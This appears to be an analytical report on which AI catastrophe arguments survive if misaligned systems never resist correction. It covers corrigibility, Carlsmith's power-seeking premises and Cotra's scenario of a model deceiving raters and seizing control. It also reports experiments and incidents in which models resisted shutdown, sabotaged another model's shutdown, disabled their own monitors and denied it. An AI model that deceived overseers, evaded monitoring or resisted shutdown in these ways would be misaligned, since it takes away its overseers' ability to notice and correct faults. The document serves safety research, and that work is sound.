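# Which AI catastrophe arguments still hold if misaligned systems never resist correction

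## What it means for an AI never to resist correction

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Researchers have published many threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how this could happen. Several of the best known begin with a misaligned system, one that pursues something other than what its developers or users intended.

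One objection to AI catastrophe arguments is that people could simply switch a misaligned system off. The usual reply is that the system would resist. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, identifies this reply as a key premise in leading arguments for existential risk, and argues that its defenders have yet to supply the substantial further assumptions and evidence it needs. This report assumes, for the sake of argument, that the reply is wrong and that no AI system ever resists when people entitled to do so shut it down, retrain it or otherwise change it. This assumption removes a necessary step from some threat models but not from others. Telling them apart requires defining exactly what "not resisting" covers, which is less than it first appears.

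### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Ordinary software doesn't resist correction. When programmers find a bug, they stop the program and change whatever they like. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argued in *Corrigibility* that future AI systems might resist. An agent that chooses whatever action scores best on some measure of success (its utility function) will usually score better on that measure if it keeps running, and better still if nobody replaces the measure. So by default it has an incentive to avoid both shutdown and modification, even if it can work out that its programmers made a mistake.

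Soares and colleagues use the word "corrigible" for an agent without this problem, one that tolerates or assists outside correction. They require at least four things of it:

1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least notifies the programmers of the breakage.
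4. It keeps the programmers able to correct it as it modifies itself or creates new systems, and any agents it creates are corrigible too.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, has the narrower aim of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley requires competence because a useless agent is easy to make safe, and developers might still build useful agents that nobody can stop. Unlike a corrigible agent, Thornley's agent need not repair the button or accept changes to its design.

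An example based on the model in Soares and colleagues shows why an agent might meddle with its shutdown button. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing its task and 2 points for shutting down on command, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 6 points. If it can give up one task point to cut the chance of a press to 10%, it expects 8.3, so it blocks the button. Raising the shutdown reward to 12 gives the agent a reason to cause a press instead. It now expects 11 points if it leaves the button alone, but 11.7 if it gives up a task point to make a press 90% likely, so it gains by alarming its programmers into pressing the button. If the shutdown reward is 10, the same as for the task, the agent gains from neither kind of meddling. The fewer task points the agent must give up to meddle, the closer the shutdown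 reward has to be to 10 to remove the incentive.

Soares and colleagues examined ways to hold an agent at that balance point and found none that met all their requirements. Thornley later proved related results for a wider class of agents, including that more patient agents will give up more now to control the button later. Under the no-resistance assumption, somebody has solved the problem, by whatever means, for every AI system in the world.

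### A weak and a strong version

Under the weak version of the assumption, systems obey every order to stop or change, but they may still hide the facts that would prompt the order. For example, a trading agent might halt as soon as its owner tells it to, yet leave its losing trades out of the daily summary. An owner who relies on those summaries would have no reason to stop or change it.

The strong version adds that systems never hide, deceive or manipulate to avoid the order. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives a similar account of corrigibility, in which an agent follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. The strong version is also the more natural reading of "does not resist", since concealing a fault to escape shutdown is a way of resisting it. Unless otherwise stated, "the no-resistance assumption" means the strong version.

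Both versions concern orders from people entitled to give them. Obeying anyone who gives an order is a different and dangerous property. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's.

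The strong version seems to support an optimistic conclusion. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) argue in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* that a system that seeks power but does not resist shutdown could do damage, but that the damage "would likely be limited" because people would shut the system down as soon as they noticed the behaviour.

But the strong version still allows many kinds of failure. A system can satisfy it without ever reporting its own faults, because staying silent about an error nobody asked about isn't resistance if the system isn't trying to avoid correction. The system also doesn't have to pause when it is unsure whether its instructions fit the situation. Even some deception is allowed. For example, a system may overstate its results because training rewarded impressive results, which misleads people but isn't an attempt to escape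 an order.

Most importantly, a system that never resists correction can still have bad goals. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is built to maximise people's internal satisfaction, tries to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resists being switched off. Even without that resistance, the agent would start drugging people, though it would stop when told to.

Carey and Everitt's "shutdown instructability", as summarised by Gunter and colleagues, is a stricter standard that would close part of this gap. An agent that meets it shuts down whenever someone asks, makes sure that someone asks whenever carrying on would do more harm than good, and is never harmful to shut down. The strong version covers only the first of these three conditions.

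Microsoft has tried to make something like this assumption true of its own models. In September 2026 it released a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which Revell (2026) describes in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* as a guide for model development in 2027 and beyond. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft also asked for feedback on the principles, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. A written requirement may not produce a trained disposition to comply, since some current models resist shutdown in tests even when instructed to allow it. The assumption also covers every developer's models, not only Microsoft's.

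### The five steps of correction

Obeying an order is only one part of correction, which has five steps: noticing a fault, understanding it, deciding to act, carrying out the correction, and repairing any damage already done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the first four as a possible sequence for intervention.

Suppose a company updates its payroll program, and the new version drops overtime pay for anyone whose shift runs past midnight. The pay slips look normal, so nobody notices until two night workers compare theirs at the end of the month. Understanding the fault takes another week, because the time clocks or a forgetful supervisor could also be to blame. A manager then decides to let the faulty version run once more, since halting payroll would leave the whole company unpaid on Friday. An administrator later carries out the correction in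 ten minutes. Repairing the damage takes longer. The company owes back pay and amended tax filings, and one worker has already fallen behind on rent.

The program never resisted anything. In a case like this, the no-resistance assumption guarantees only the ten-minute step. The strong version also rules out deliberately obstructing the three earlier steps, so an AI payroll system would not falsify pay slips to protect itself from the administrator. But it would not ensure that anybody read them or help affected employees pay their rent.

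The ten minutes apply only if stopping a component also stops the process it belongs to. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the two. If other programs have already acted on the output, or other copies are running elsewhere, people have to know that these exist, find them and halt them too, even though none of them will resist.

Gunter and colleagues' conclusion depends on someone noticing the behaviour. If people spot it early, understand what it means and act at once, a system that obeys will do limited damage. The dispute is over how often those conditions hold, and whether the system resists correction doesn't affect that.

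Perez's evidence suggests that people often do not stop a machine even when they can. The clearest example does not involve AI. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person that July, somebody pressed one within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot prove that the campaign worked, but pressing a button would have stopped the escalator both times, and the results were very different.

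Perez also sets out six scenarios in which a stop fails, only one of which involves a system that may resist. In another, an agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. In a third, an assistant drifts beyond its task through small, individually sensible actions, none of which looks like a reason to intervene. The scenario with the best data comes from aviation, where pilots are required to go around if a landing approach is unstable but do so in about 3% of such approaches.

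Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 incidents involving AI systems already in use, drawn from a public database of AI harms. No stop occurred in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, fraud, deepfakes and biased scoring mostly continued because people lacked the legal authority to intervene, while incidents with vehicles, robots and autonomous agents mostly continued because people lacked the technical means. A database of harms will seldom include faults that somebody caught in time, so the 80% figure may not hold for AI faults in general. The incidents are also not catastrophes, but they do establish that harm without a stop is a common pattern.

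### When severe harm becomes existential

A fault that nobody corrects in time can do great damage and still fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three endpoints that would qualify:

- **Human extinction:** no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- **Irreversible civilisational collapse:** people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation.
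- **Permanent human disempowerment:** humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over its long-term course, along with any realistic way of regaining it. People might be numerous and prosperous all the while.

The endpoints can overlap, and each is permanent by definition. A disaster that killed billions would be neither extinction nor irreversible collapse if the survivors could rebuild. An argument for existential risk therefore has to show that AI could cause a terrible disaster and also explain why recovery would fail.

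Sienicki and Sienicki describe an illustrative series of barriers between a misaligned system and a permanent loss. In their series, technical alignment fails first, so the system pursues something its designers did not intend. Evaluators miss the danger, or find it but convince nobody. Containment fails, perhaps because operators granted broad access for convenience. Governance fails to keep the system out of use. Intervention comes too late or stops only part of the activity. The result may be a civilisation-scale catastrophe, but it becomes existential only if the last barrier, preservation or recovery, also fails. Real pathways can skip barriers. For example, a person may misuse a system that follows instructions perfectly, in which case technical alignment has not failed.

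The same paper puts the relation in terms of probability. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, E the event that at least one endpoint comes about, and Q the chance of avoiding every endpoint given that C has happened. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

If the chance of catastrophe were 10% and Q were 95%, the first term would contribute 0.5%. (These numbers are illustrative; Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any of them.) The second term covers routes that involve no disaster, such as a slow, permanent loss of human influence.

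The no-resistance assumption mainly affects the intervention barrier. The strong version also helps evaluation, because a system that hides a dangerous ability during testing to escape retraining is avoiding correction. Neither version helps people rebuild after a catastrophe, and neither obviously affects a loss of influence that people never try to reverse.

### Testing an argument against the assumption

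We can test whether a threat model still holds by identifying which step of correction fails in it and why. People might not notice the fault, might notice it but be unable to agree on stopping the system, or might stop it only after the damage is permanent. The threat model still holds if human inattention, competing interests or lack of time would be enough to cause that failure, without the AI system disobeying or deceiving anyone.

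The answers give a verdict under each version of the assumption. An argument *falls* if the assumption removes a step it needs, is *weakened* if only part of it still holds, and *stands* if the assumption doesn't affect it. The two verdicts can differ. For example, an argument might describe a system that hides a dangerous ability from its developers, who would otherwise retrain it, and then uses the ability to do irreversible harm before anyone can give an order. That argument stands under the weak version and falls under the strong one. If the developers instead missed the ability because nobody thought to test for it, the argument stands under both.

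## Takeover by a power-seeking AI

The takeover argument depends on resistance to correction more than any other threat model does. In this scenario, a misaligned system gathers so much power that people permanently lose control of their future, and it keeps that power when they try to take it back. The argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. Steve Omohundro set out this idea in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. For example, a system built to design vaccines and one built to trade shares have different final goals, but extra computers and money would help with both.

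Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes five of these convergent goals from Bostrom. Two of them, self-preservation and protecting current goals, lead a system to resist correction, for the reasons Soares and colleagues gave. The other three, improving its own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources, are compatible with the no-resistance assumption. A system could collect money, computers and influence and still stop when told.

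Simple systems already learn to collect resources. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, rewarding the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. The agents got no reward for touching the blocks and ramps around them, but both teams learned to use them, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could get to them. Carlsmith points out that the environment was very simple and the researchers weren't trying to discourage the behaviour.

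A system can be misaligned without seeking power. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI that runs an electrical grid is supposed to supply two towns, but its faulty objectives lead it to supply only one during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the fault doesn't threaten humanity's future because the system isn't hacking into more computers or stopping engineers from taking it off the grid. Carlsmith treats the link between misalignment and power-seeking as an empirical claim that could turn out false. For instance, training might produce planners that never consider power-seeking plans.

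### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would let them do. He gives each premise of the argument a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Needs resistance to correction? |
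|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | No |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | No |
| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than systems that wouldn't | 40% | Partly |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Partly |
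| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | Yes, with one exception |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No |

The six figures multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit the premises exactly, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He considers the numbers rough, and when he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The first figure dates from before AI agents did routine coding work inside AI companies. Setting it to 100% would raise the product to about 8%.

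Premise 3 only partly depends on resistance, because a dangerous system can look attractive to deploy for several reasons. It might pretend to be safer than it is, which the strong version rules out if the aim is to escape retraining. But Carlsmith also expects developers to deploy risky systems because they overrate their own control, or because a competitor will deploy one if they don't. Premise 4 can also come true without any refusal, if a system seizes assets and does great damage before anyone tells it to stop.

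Premise 5 is different because of the word "permanently". People who have lost power to an AI will usually want it back, so something has to defeat their attempts for as long as humanity lasts. In the published argument, the AI itself mostly does this. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of catastrophe arguments, summarises Carlsmith as holding that correction after deployment seems to require people to be at least as powerful as the systems they are correcting. Under the no-resistance assumption, they don't need to be, so a clerk with the right authority could stop a system that could outwit a government.

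If the assumption that AIs never resist correction cut premise 5 from 40% to 4% and left the other premises unchanged, Carlsmith's total would drop from about 5% to about 0.5%. The 4% is only an illustration, and premises 3 and 4 would probably fall as well. But the first four premises multiply to about 13.5%, which is Carlsmith's probability of extremely expensive AI failures, and a good part of that would remain even if no AI resisted.

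### A model that behaves well until control slips

Carlsmith says little about how training would produce a power-seeking system. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, fills the gap with a story about an imaginary company, Magma, and its model, Alex. She makes three simplifying assumptions. Companies race to build the most powerful models they can. Training on human feedback across many kinds of task is enough to produce a model that can do advanced science. And Magma takes only obvious safety measures, such as penalising bad behaviour when it sees it. The story then has five steps:

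1. Magma trains Alex to be competent and to behave safely, as far as human raters can tell.
2. Alex becomes good at making creative, long-term plans.
3. Alex comes to understand its own situation, including how its training works and what its raters like.
4. Alex learns to "play the training game". It looks safe and helpful at all times, and deceives its raters whenever that earns a higher score.
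5. Magma deploys huge numbers of copies, which speed up research until people can't follow what is going on. Seizing control is now the best way for Alex to get what it is after, and it defends that control against people.

Steps 1 to 3 don't involve resisting correction, and step 4 does only in part. Even the strong version allows a model to flatter its raters for a higher score, but not to avoid retraining by hiding a plan to seize control. Step 5, as Cotra describes it, fails under both versions because Alex fights off people trying to regain control.

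Her story also shows why catching an early attempt might not help. If Magma notices Alex trying to get round its security, the obvious response is a large penalty. Cotra expects this to teach Alex to wait for a move that people couldn't catch and punish. Carlsmith similarly worries that penalties for lying may only teach a system to tell lies that nobody detects. Under the strong version, this problem largely disappears. A retrained system wouldn't hide any remaining fault to avoid more retraining, so early failures would be much better evidence about what still needed fixing.

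Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a bleaker conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can't choose the goals a modern AI ends up with, because they grow it through training rather than design it piece by piece. A superintelligence with alien goals would then use the world's resources for its own ends, and people would die because they were in the way. The book's illustrative scenario relies heavily on an AI that works in secret and can't be stopped, so assuming that misaligned systems never resist correction removes much of it. The claim that a superintelligence might kill people just by using land, energy and materials doesn't depend on resistance in the same way. Paul Christiano's influence-seeking systems, which please their overseers until a crisis makes that unnecessary, are the same kind of case as Alex.

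### If a system may hide but must obey

The weak version lets Alex conceal its aims indefinitely. Suppose it has done so for years and now runs laboratories, ports and power stations while sending its owners false reports. An engineer then discovers the truth, someone with authority orders every copy to stop, and they all do. People still have a lot to clear up, but the takeover has ended because only Alex's copies were carrying it out.

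Concealment can therefore end in a permanent loss only if the order never comes or comes too late. Cotra describes one way it might never come. When people ask to see what is running in the data centre, Alex shows them impressive records that it has made up, so they are deceived like the hero of *The Truman Show*, who doesn't know that his whole town is a television set. A system in this position would never have to disobey, because nobody would see a reason to give the order.

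But the deception would have to fool everyone entitled to order a stop, along with any AI systems they use as monitors, and it could never fail. Carlsmith notes that some routes to power, such as manufacturing or developing technology, may need large and noticeable infrastructure. Under the weak version, people also have an easy defence that they lack in the original argument, because they can order a stop without proof of wrongdoing. They could pause systems on a schedule, or on a hunch, and inspect them while nothing was running. They might still miss the fault, since a system that may hide facts could have doctored its records before the pause. All the same, the takeover argument is clearly weaker. It still holds where concealment is complete and lasting, or where the harm happens quickly once concealment ends.

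Obedience can also reduce what a system gains from a takeover. Suppose Alex earns 1 point a day by working as Magma intends and 10 points a day once it controls its own rewards. Magma plans to run Alex for 1,000 days but will shut it down permanently if it discovers a takeover. Working as intended would earn Alex 1,000 points, so a takeover would earn more only if it went unstopped for more than 100 days. A system that can hide its takeover might manage that. If people would notice and order a shutdown within a week, the takeover would earn at most 70 points, and a system that plans ahead would have no reason to try it.

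### If a system neither hides nor refuses

Under the strong version, a system can still gain power. It might do so openly without people noticing, since it need not volunteer information that nobody has asked for. For example, an AI that manages an investment fund might buy control of most of a region's grain terminals over several years because this improves its returns. Each purchase appears in a public filing. When a regulator eventually adds them up and the owners order the system to stop and give up control, it complies.

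Whether people can get the power back then depends on what kind of power it is. The system can hand over shares, passwords, servers and unspent money. If asked where its copies are running, it can't hide them to keep them running. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many backup copies that people couldn't remove them all without shutting down the internet. That example is much weaker under the strong version, because the copies would neither hide nor refuse to shut down.

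Some changes are harder to reverse. The fund can hand over the terminals, but it can't revive the companies it drove out of business. If its lobbying changed a law, a legislature has to change it back. People who grew rich alongside the system may want to keep their gains, and the assumption covers only AI systems. A system that gradually and lawfully acquired ownership of everything might also leave nobody clearly entitled to give it orders. Doing so to escape correction would count as resistance, but it could also happen as a by-product of ordinary business, and the assumption wouldn't prevent that.

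These obstacles are serious, but they differ in kind from the one in the original argument, which is an intelligent opponent. Carlsmith fears power-seeking systems more than industrial accidents because nuclear contamination, though hard to clean up, doesn't try to avoid being cleaned up, as an intelligent opponent would. Under the strong version, there is no such opponent, and the damage is much more like contamination. It may be vast, but no AI would be working to prevent its repair. A takeover would then be permanent only if physics or human choices made it so.

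### Damage done before any order comes

The argument still holds for one kind of takeover, in which a system causes an irreversible catastrophe so early or so quickly that no order to stop reaches it in time. The system's willingness to stop would not help if everyone who could give the order were already dead. Carlsmith's list of destructive means includes biological and nuclear weapons, weaponised drones, and attacks on the food, water, air and energy that people need. He adds that enough indifference to those needs could have the same effect as an attack.

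In Carlsmith's account, a system might harm people because they threaten to interfere with its goals or because they compete with it for resources. A system that never resists correction has no need to kill people to prevent interference, but it might still destroy their farmland to build something it values more.

Alex earned its points gradually, so it lost nearly all of them if it was stopped early, but some goals can be achieved in a single act. A system that expects people to stop it as soon as they notice what it is doing, and that won't resist, has reason to prefer plans that finish before they notice. Acting fast doesn't involve hiding, deceiving or disobeying, so even the strong version of the assumption permits it. The assumption could therefore make a few plans more attractive, though only to systems that already have the means to carry them out.

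The remaining threat is much narrower than the original. It requires the system to have extremely destructive capabilities within reach and to use them before anyone intervenes, but not to defeat humanity in a long contest or hold power afterwards. Under the strong version, the familiar argument, in which people try and fail to reverse a takeover, *falls*. An argument about speed and irreversibility *stands*. In that argument, seeking power may be how the system got hold of dangerous equipment, but it isn't what makes the loss permanent.

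### Objections to the claim that shutdown would be hard

The more likely misaligned systems were to resist correction, the more the assumption reduces the total risk. Thorstad doubts that the published arguments show resistance is likely in the cases that matter most. He asks whether it is hard to build competent agents that shut down on request *when continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe*. An agent that ignores a shutdown request to finish some homework might still comply when humanity is at stake.

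Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, first questions the step from what would be useful to agents to what they will do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An AI may have many goals too, so anyone predicting a takeover must show that it would want power badly enough to accept humanity's disempowerment to get it. Thorstad thinks the usual examples of misaligned goals come from very simple systems. When he asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

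The best reply is that good answers are weak evidence of good motives. Carlsmith points out that a capable system will know what its testers want to see whether or not it shares their values. Cotra adds that a drive to help people, a drive for high scores and some stranger drive could all produce identical behaviour in the laboratory, in which case training wouldn't favour the drive to help. She concedes that a drive to help is more likely than a random goal, because training would have rewarded it early on. The reply answers only part of Thorstad's point. It shows that nobody can infer safety from polite refusals, but it doesn't show that training normally produces dangerous motives.

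Thornley's theorem concerns agents that can influence whether somebody presses their shutdown button. Thorstad thinks it leaves out the moment when a person asks the agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. Similarly, he argues, an urgent request to stop is evidence that people expect something terrible if the agent carries on, and an agent that cares about what people want should then prefer to stop.

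This works for an agent that treats human wishes as a guide to what it should do. An agent with a fixed, different goal learns from the same request that somebody is about to interfere. Soares and colleagues were concerned with this second kind of agent. Thorstad accepts that defenders could assume an agent is this indifferent to people, but says they must then argue for the assumption. He is right, and the theorem alone can't justify it.

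Thorstad also criticises a result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about agents in situations they never met in training. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that produces the best possible behaviour in training. If a reward function favours shutting down, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to will make a sufficiently patient agent prefer to carry on. The two functions fit the training data equally well. The more such states there are, the smaller the share of functions that favour shutdown. Thorstad replies that learning doesn't work like this, because people and modern AI systems carry lessons over to new cases. Somebody who has learned not to steal garden snakes, for example, won't start wondering whether to steal an albino one.

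That seems a fair criticism of the equal-likelihood assumption, but the wider argument doesn't need it. In Cotra's story, Alex attempts a takeover because it generalises *well*. Training taught it to find whatever strategy earns the most reward, and after deployment the best strategy is to seize control of the reward, so better generalisation makes the problem worse. Her version depends on a claim about what training teaches, which evidence from real models can support or weaken.

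Finally, Thorstad argues that preventing resistance can make agents perform worse. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid games to have no preference between short and long runs, so that they would have no reason to avoid shutdown. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent can gather both available coins if it first presses a button that delays the end of the game. An ordinary agent often learns to press it. An agent trained to be neutral picks at random between the short game and the long one, so it collects fewer coins on average, and the loss grows as more coins become available in the long game. This example covers only one technique, and another might reduce performance less. But if all the reliable techniques reduce performance substantially, some developers will skip them to keep up with competitors. That would undermine the no-resistance assumption, which has to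 hold for every developer.

### What happens when researchers try to shut models down

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran what Thorstad calls the most comprehensive test so far. They asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, the researchers told the models that the next use of the command would trigger a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the test, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

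Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance in some models. When the researchers added an instruction to the user prompt to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they specified that models should allow shutdown even if it interrupted their task. It dropped to 2% only when they stated that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

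*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Neel Nanda and their team at Google DeepMind, examined a similar test that Palisade Research had introduced. It used a stricter measure, counting a model as compliant only if it ran the command immediately. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of runs when its instructions didn't mention shutdown and in 84% when they warned it to allow shutdown. When the team told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction and that it should keep running the command, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It did so again when told that it would be wiped and replaced with a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with the clarified instructions, across 500 runs.

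The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was usually trying to finish the maths task, which the user had also asked for. When they moved the shutdown request to after the task, all three models always complied. Google DeepMind concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, but warned that resistance might return in a modified test. The models may also not have treated the threat as real. In a third of the runs where Gemini received no warning and failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

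Thorstad draws on this work to argue that the experiments provide little evidence about catastrophe. He notes that nothing harmful was at stake in the maths test, that it was one study of one task, that most of the persistent resistance came from one model, and that better instructions removed the problem in the follow-up.

The lack of real stakes is hard to fix. Cotra points out that nobody can safely test a model in a situation where civilisation is vulnerable to it, so evidence about that case will always be indirect. The worry about a single study has weakened. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models acted to save other models. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had a history of positive interaction with. That would also break the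 no-resistance assumption, which covers every attempt to obstruct correction. A Google DeepMind team had found that self-preserving sabotage almost vanished once prompts stopped stressing the importance of a goal, but according to Fortune, the Berkeley and Santa Cruz prompts never stressed it.

Although one model caused most of the trouble, a takeover would need only one such model. The average behaviour of thirteen models is good evidence about how hard it is to train compliance, which is Thorstad's question, but less useful for judging whether every developer will succeed.

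Commenters on the Google DeepMind post disagreed about what the effect of better instructions shows. One argued that the models had reasoned exactly as instrumental convergence predicts, avoiding shutdown because it would stop them from finishing their task. On this view, a firm instruction merely outweighs that reasoning, and developers can't write one for every harmful shortcut a future system might find. Another answered that avoiding shutdown to finish one assigned task is much narrower than a general habit of self-preservation, and that the narrow explanation fits all the data. The experiments can't settle this, but they do show that a model can resist shutdown without any wish to survive, simply because it gives too much weight to finishing its task.

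Something similar may have happened outside a test. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring during tasks and that one of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the agents were doing internal coding work and that OpenAI didn't rank the incidents among its most severe. One agent, which had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts. The other removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't.

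The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not worked out whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. Evasion would directly violate the strong version. Excessive zeal might not, since an agent that removes a monitor by accident isn't trying to avoid correction. Either way, the people in charge became less able to notice faults, which they must do before they can correct them. These incidents, along with the experiments in which models dodged shutdown, show that nobody can yet assume real systems won't resist correction.

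## Systems that score well on the wrong measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a catastrophe that begins with AI systems pursuing the targets people set for them, whereas a takeover begins with a system pursuing a goal nobody gave it. Part II of the paper is about influence-seeking systems that break down together, but Part I, "You get what you measure", is about AI systems that become extremely good at hitting targets that only roughly match what people want. Christiano thinks this could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe", in which people gradually lose control of their future without anyone attacking them.

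### Why measurable targets pull results off course

Machine learning relies on trial and error. Developers score a system's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works best when they can measure the result quickly. In Christiano's example, anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was good.

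Christiano also says it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, to raise people's stated satisfaction than to help them live well, and to increase their wealth on paper than their real control over resources.

The problem is older than AI. For example, the police management method CompStat holds officers to account for crime figures. Eckhouse modelled the incentives it creates and showed that such monitoring can push even public-spirited officials towards work that doesn't serve the public. Christiano claims that machine learning will widen the gap between the measure and the goal, because it can search through far more strategies than people could try.

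A wider search isn't always harmful. Suppose a plan's score is its real benefit plus an unrelated measurement error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. However many plans the system tries, on average half of the top-scoring plan's lead over a typical plan will be real. A wider search becomes harmful when errors can be much bigger than any real benefit. For example, no policing plan will abolish burglary, but closing every police station might cut *reported* burglary to almost nothing. A police chief would never consider that plan, but a system that searches millions of plans may find one that works the same way and is much harder to recognise.

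### Three rounds of correction

A hypothetical city has 1,000 burglaries a year, and residents report 600 of them. The city trains an AI system to run its burglary unit and rewards it for reducing the number of reports.

The system tries hundreds of small changes. One of the most successful is a longer report form that asks for receipts. Many victims abandon it halfway through, and reports fall to 300. Then a councillor whose window has been broken also gives up on the form, and she complains. The city orders the system to restore the old form, and it does so the same afternoon.

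The city also improves its measure by adding a yearly survey of residents, which puts burglaries at 900. The system now learns that people who get a reassuring phone call shortly before the survey tend to leave out minor break-ins. The count drops to 500. This time the insurers object, because their claims haven't fallen. The city bans the calls, and the system again complies at once. The city then adds insurance claims to the measure, which brings the count up to 950.

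In the third round, the system moves patrols to streets where most people have insurance and answer surveys, and the burglars move to streets where few people are insured or answer surveys. The count falls to 450, the lowest in the city's history, but there are still 1,000 burglaries a year.

Each correction made the measure more accurate but also removed an independent check on it. The insurers could expose the second fault only because the system wasn't yet trying to reduce their claims. By the third round, the figures include every source that might have contradicted them. The families who now suffer most of the burglaries know something is wrong, but nobody at city hall is collecting their accounts.

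The system would accept a third correction as readily as the first two. The mayor could order it to protect the uninsured streets if anyone told the mayor that the burglars had gone there. Of the five steps of correction, noticing and understanding have failed, but carrying out the order would still take only an afternoon.

The city could switch the system off and give the work back to detectives without first finding out what is wrong with it. But somebody would have to want to do that, and the detectives did worse on every figure the city collects. So the argument requires only that people see no good reason to stop the system, even if they could.

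Christiano expects people to keep up for a while by recognising such problems, improving the measures and adding restrictions. He thinks this work will become too difficult for unaided human reasoning as the arrangement grows more complicated. He expects people will then hand the work to AI systems as well, and judge those systems by results they can measure.

### How the warnings fail

Christiano published a longer story in 2021 that describes this process across a whole economy. AI systems run factories, make investments and design military drones. People can no longer follow the reasoning behind any of it, so they judge the systems by results.

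The early faults are easy to understand. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter with no revenue behind it. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the city's outgoing communications to make everything look fine. People fix these faults by penalising advisers when fraud later comes to light, replacing false audit figures with corrected ones, and checking the city by satellite. The systems learn to avoid anything that will eventually look bad.

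Over time, though, machines come to build and maintain most of the sensors, audits and communications that would reveal a problem. Investigators who take a factory apart find huge numbers of robots and components whose purpose they can't work out. Ordinary AI auditors tell them there is no problem. Auditors trained to be more sceptical always find one, but can't demonstrate it in a way people understand. The public hears so many alarming reports that it stops reacting to them. By then, the systems people rely on for warnings are optimising for an absence of reported problems.

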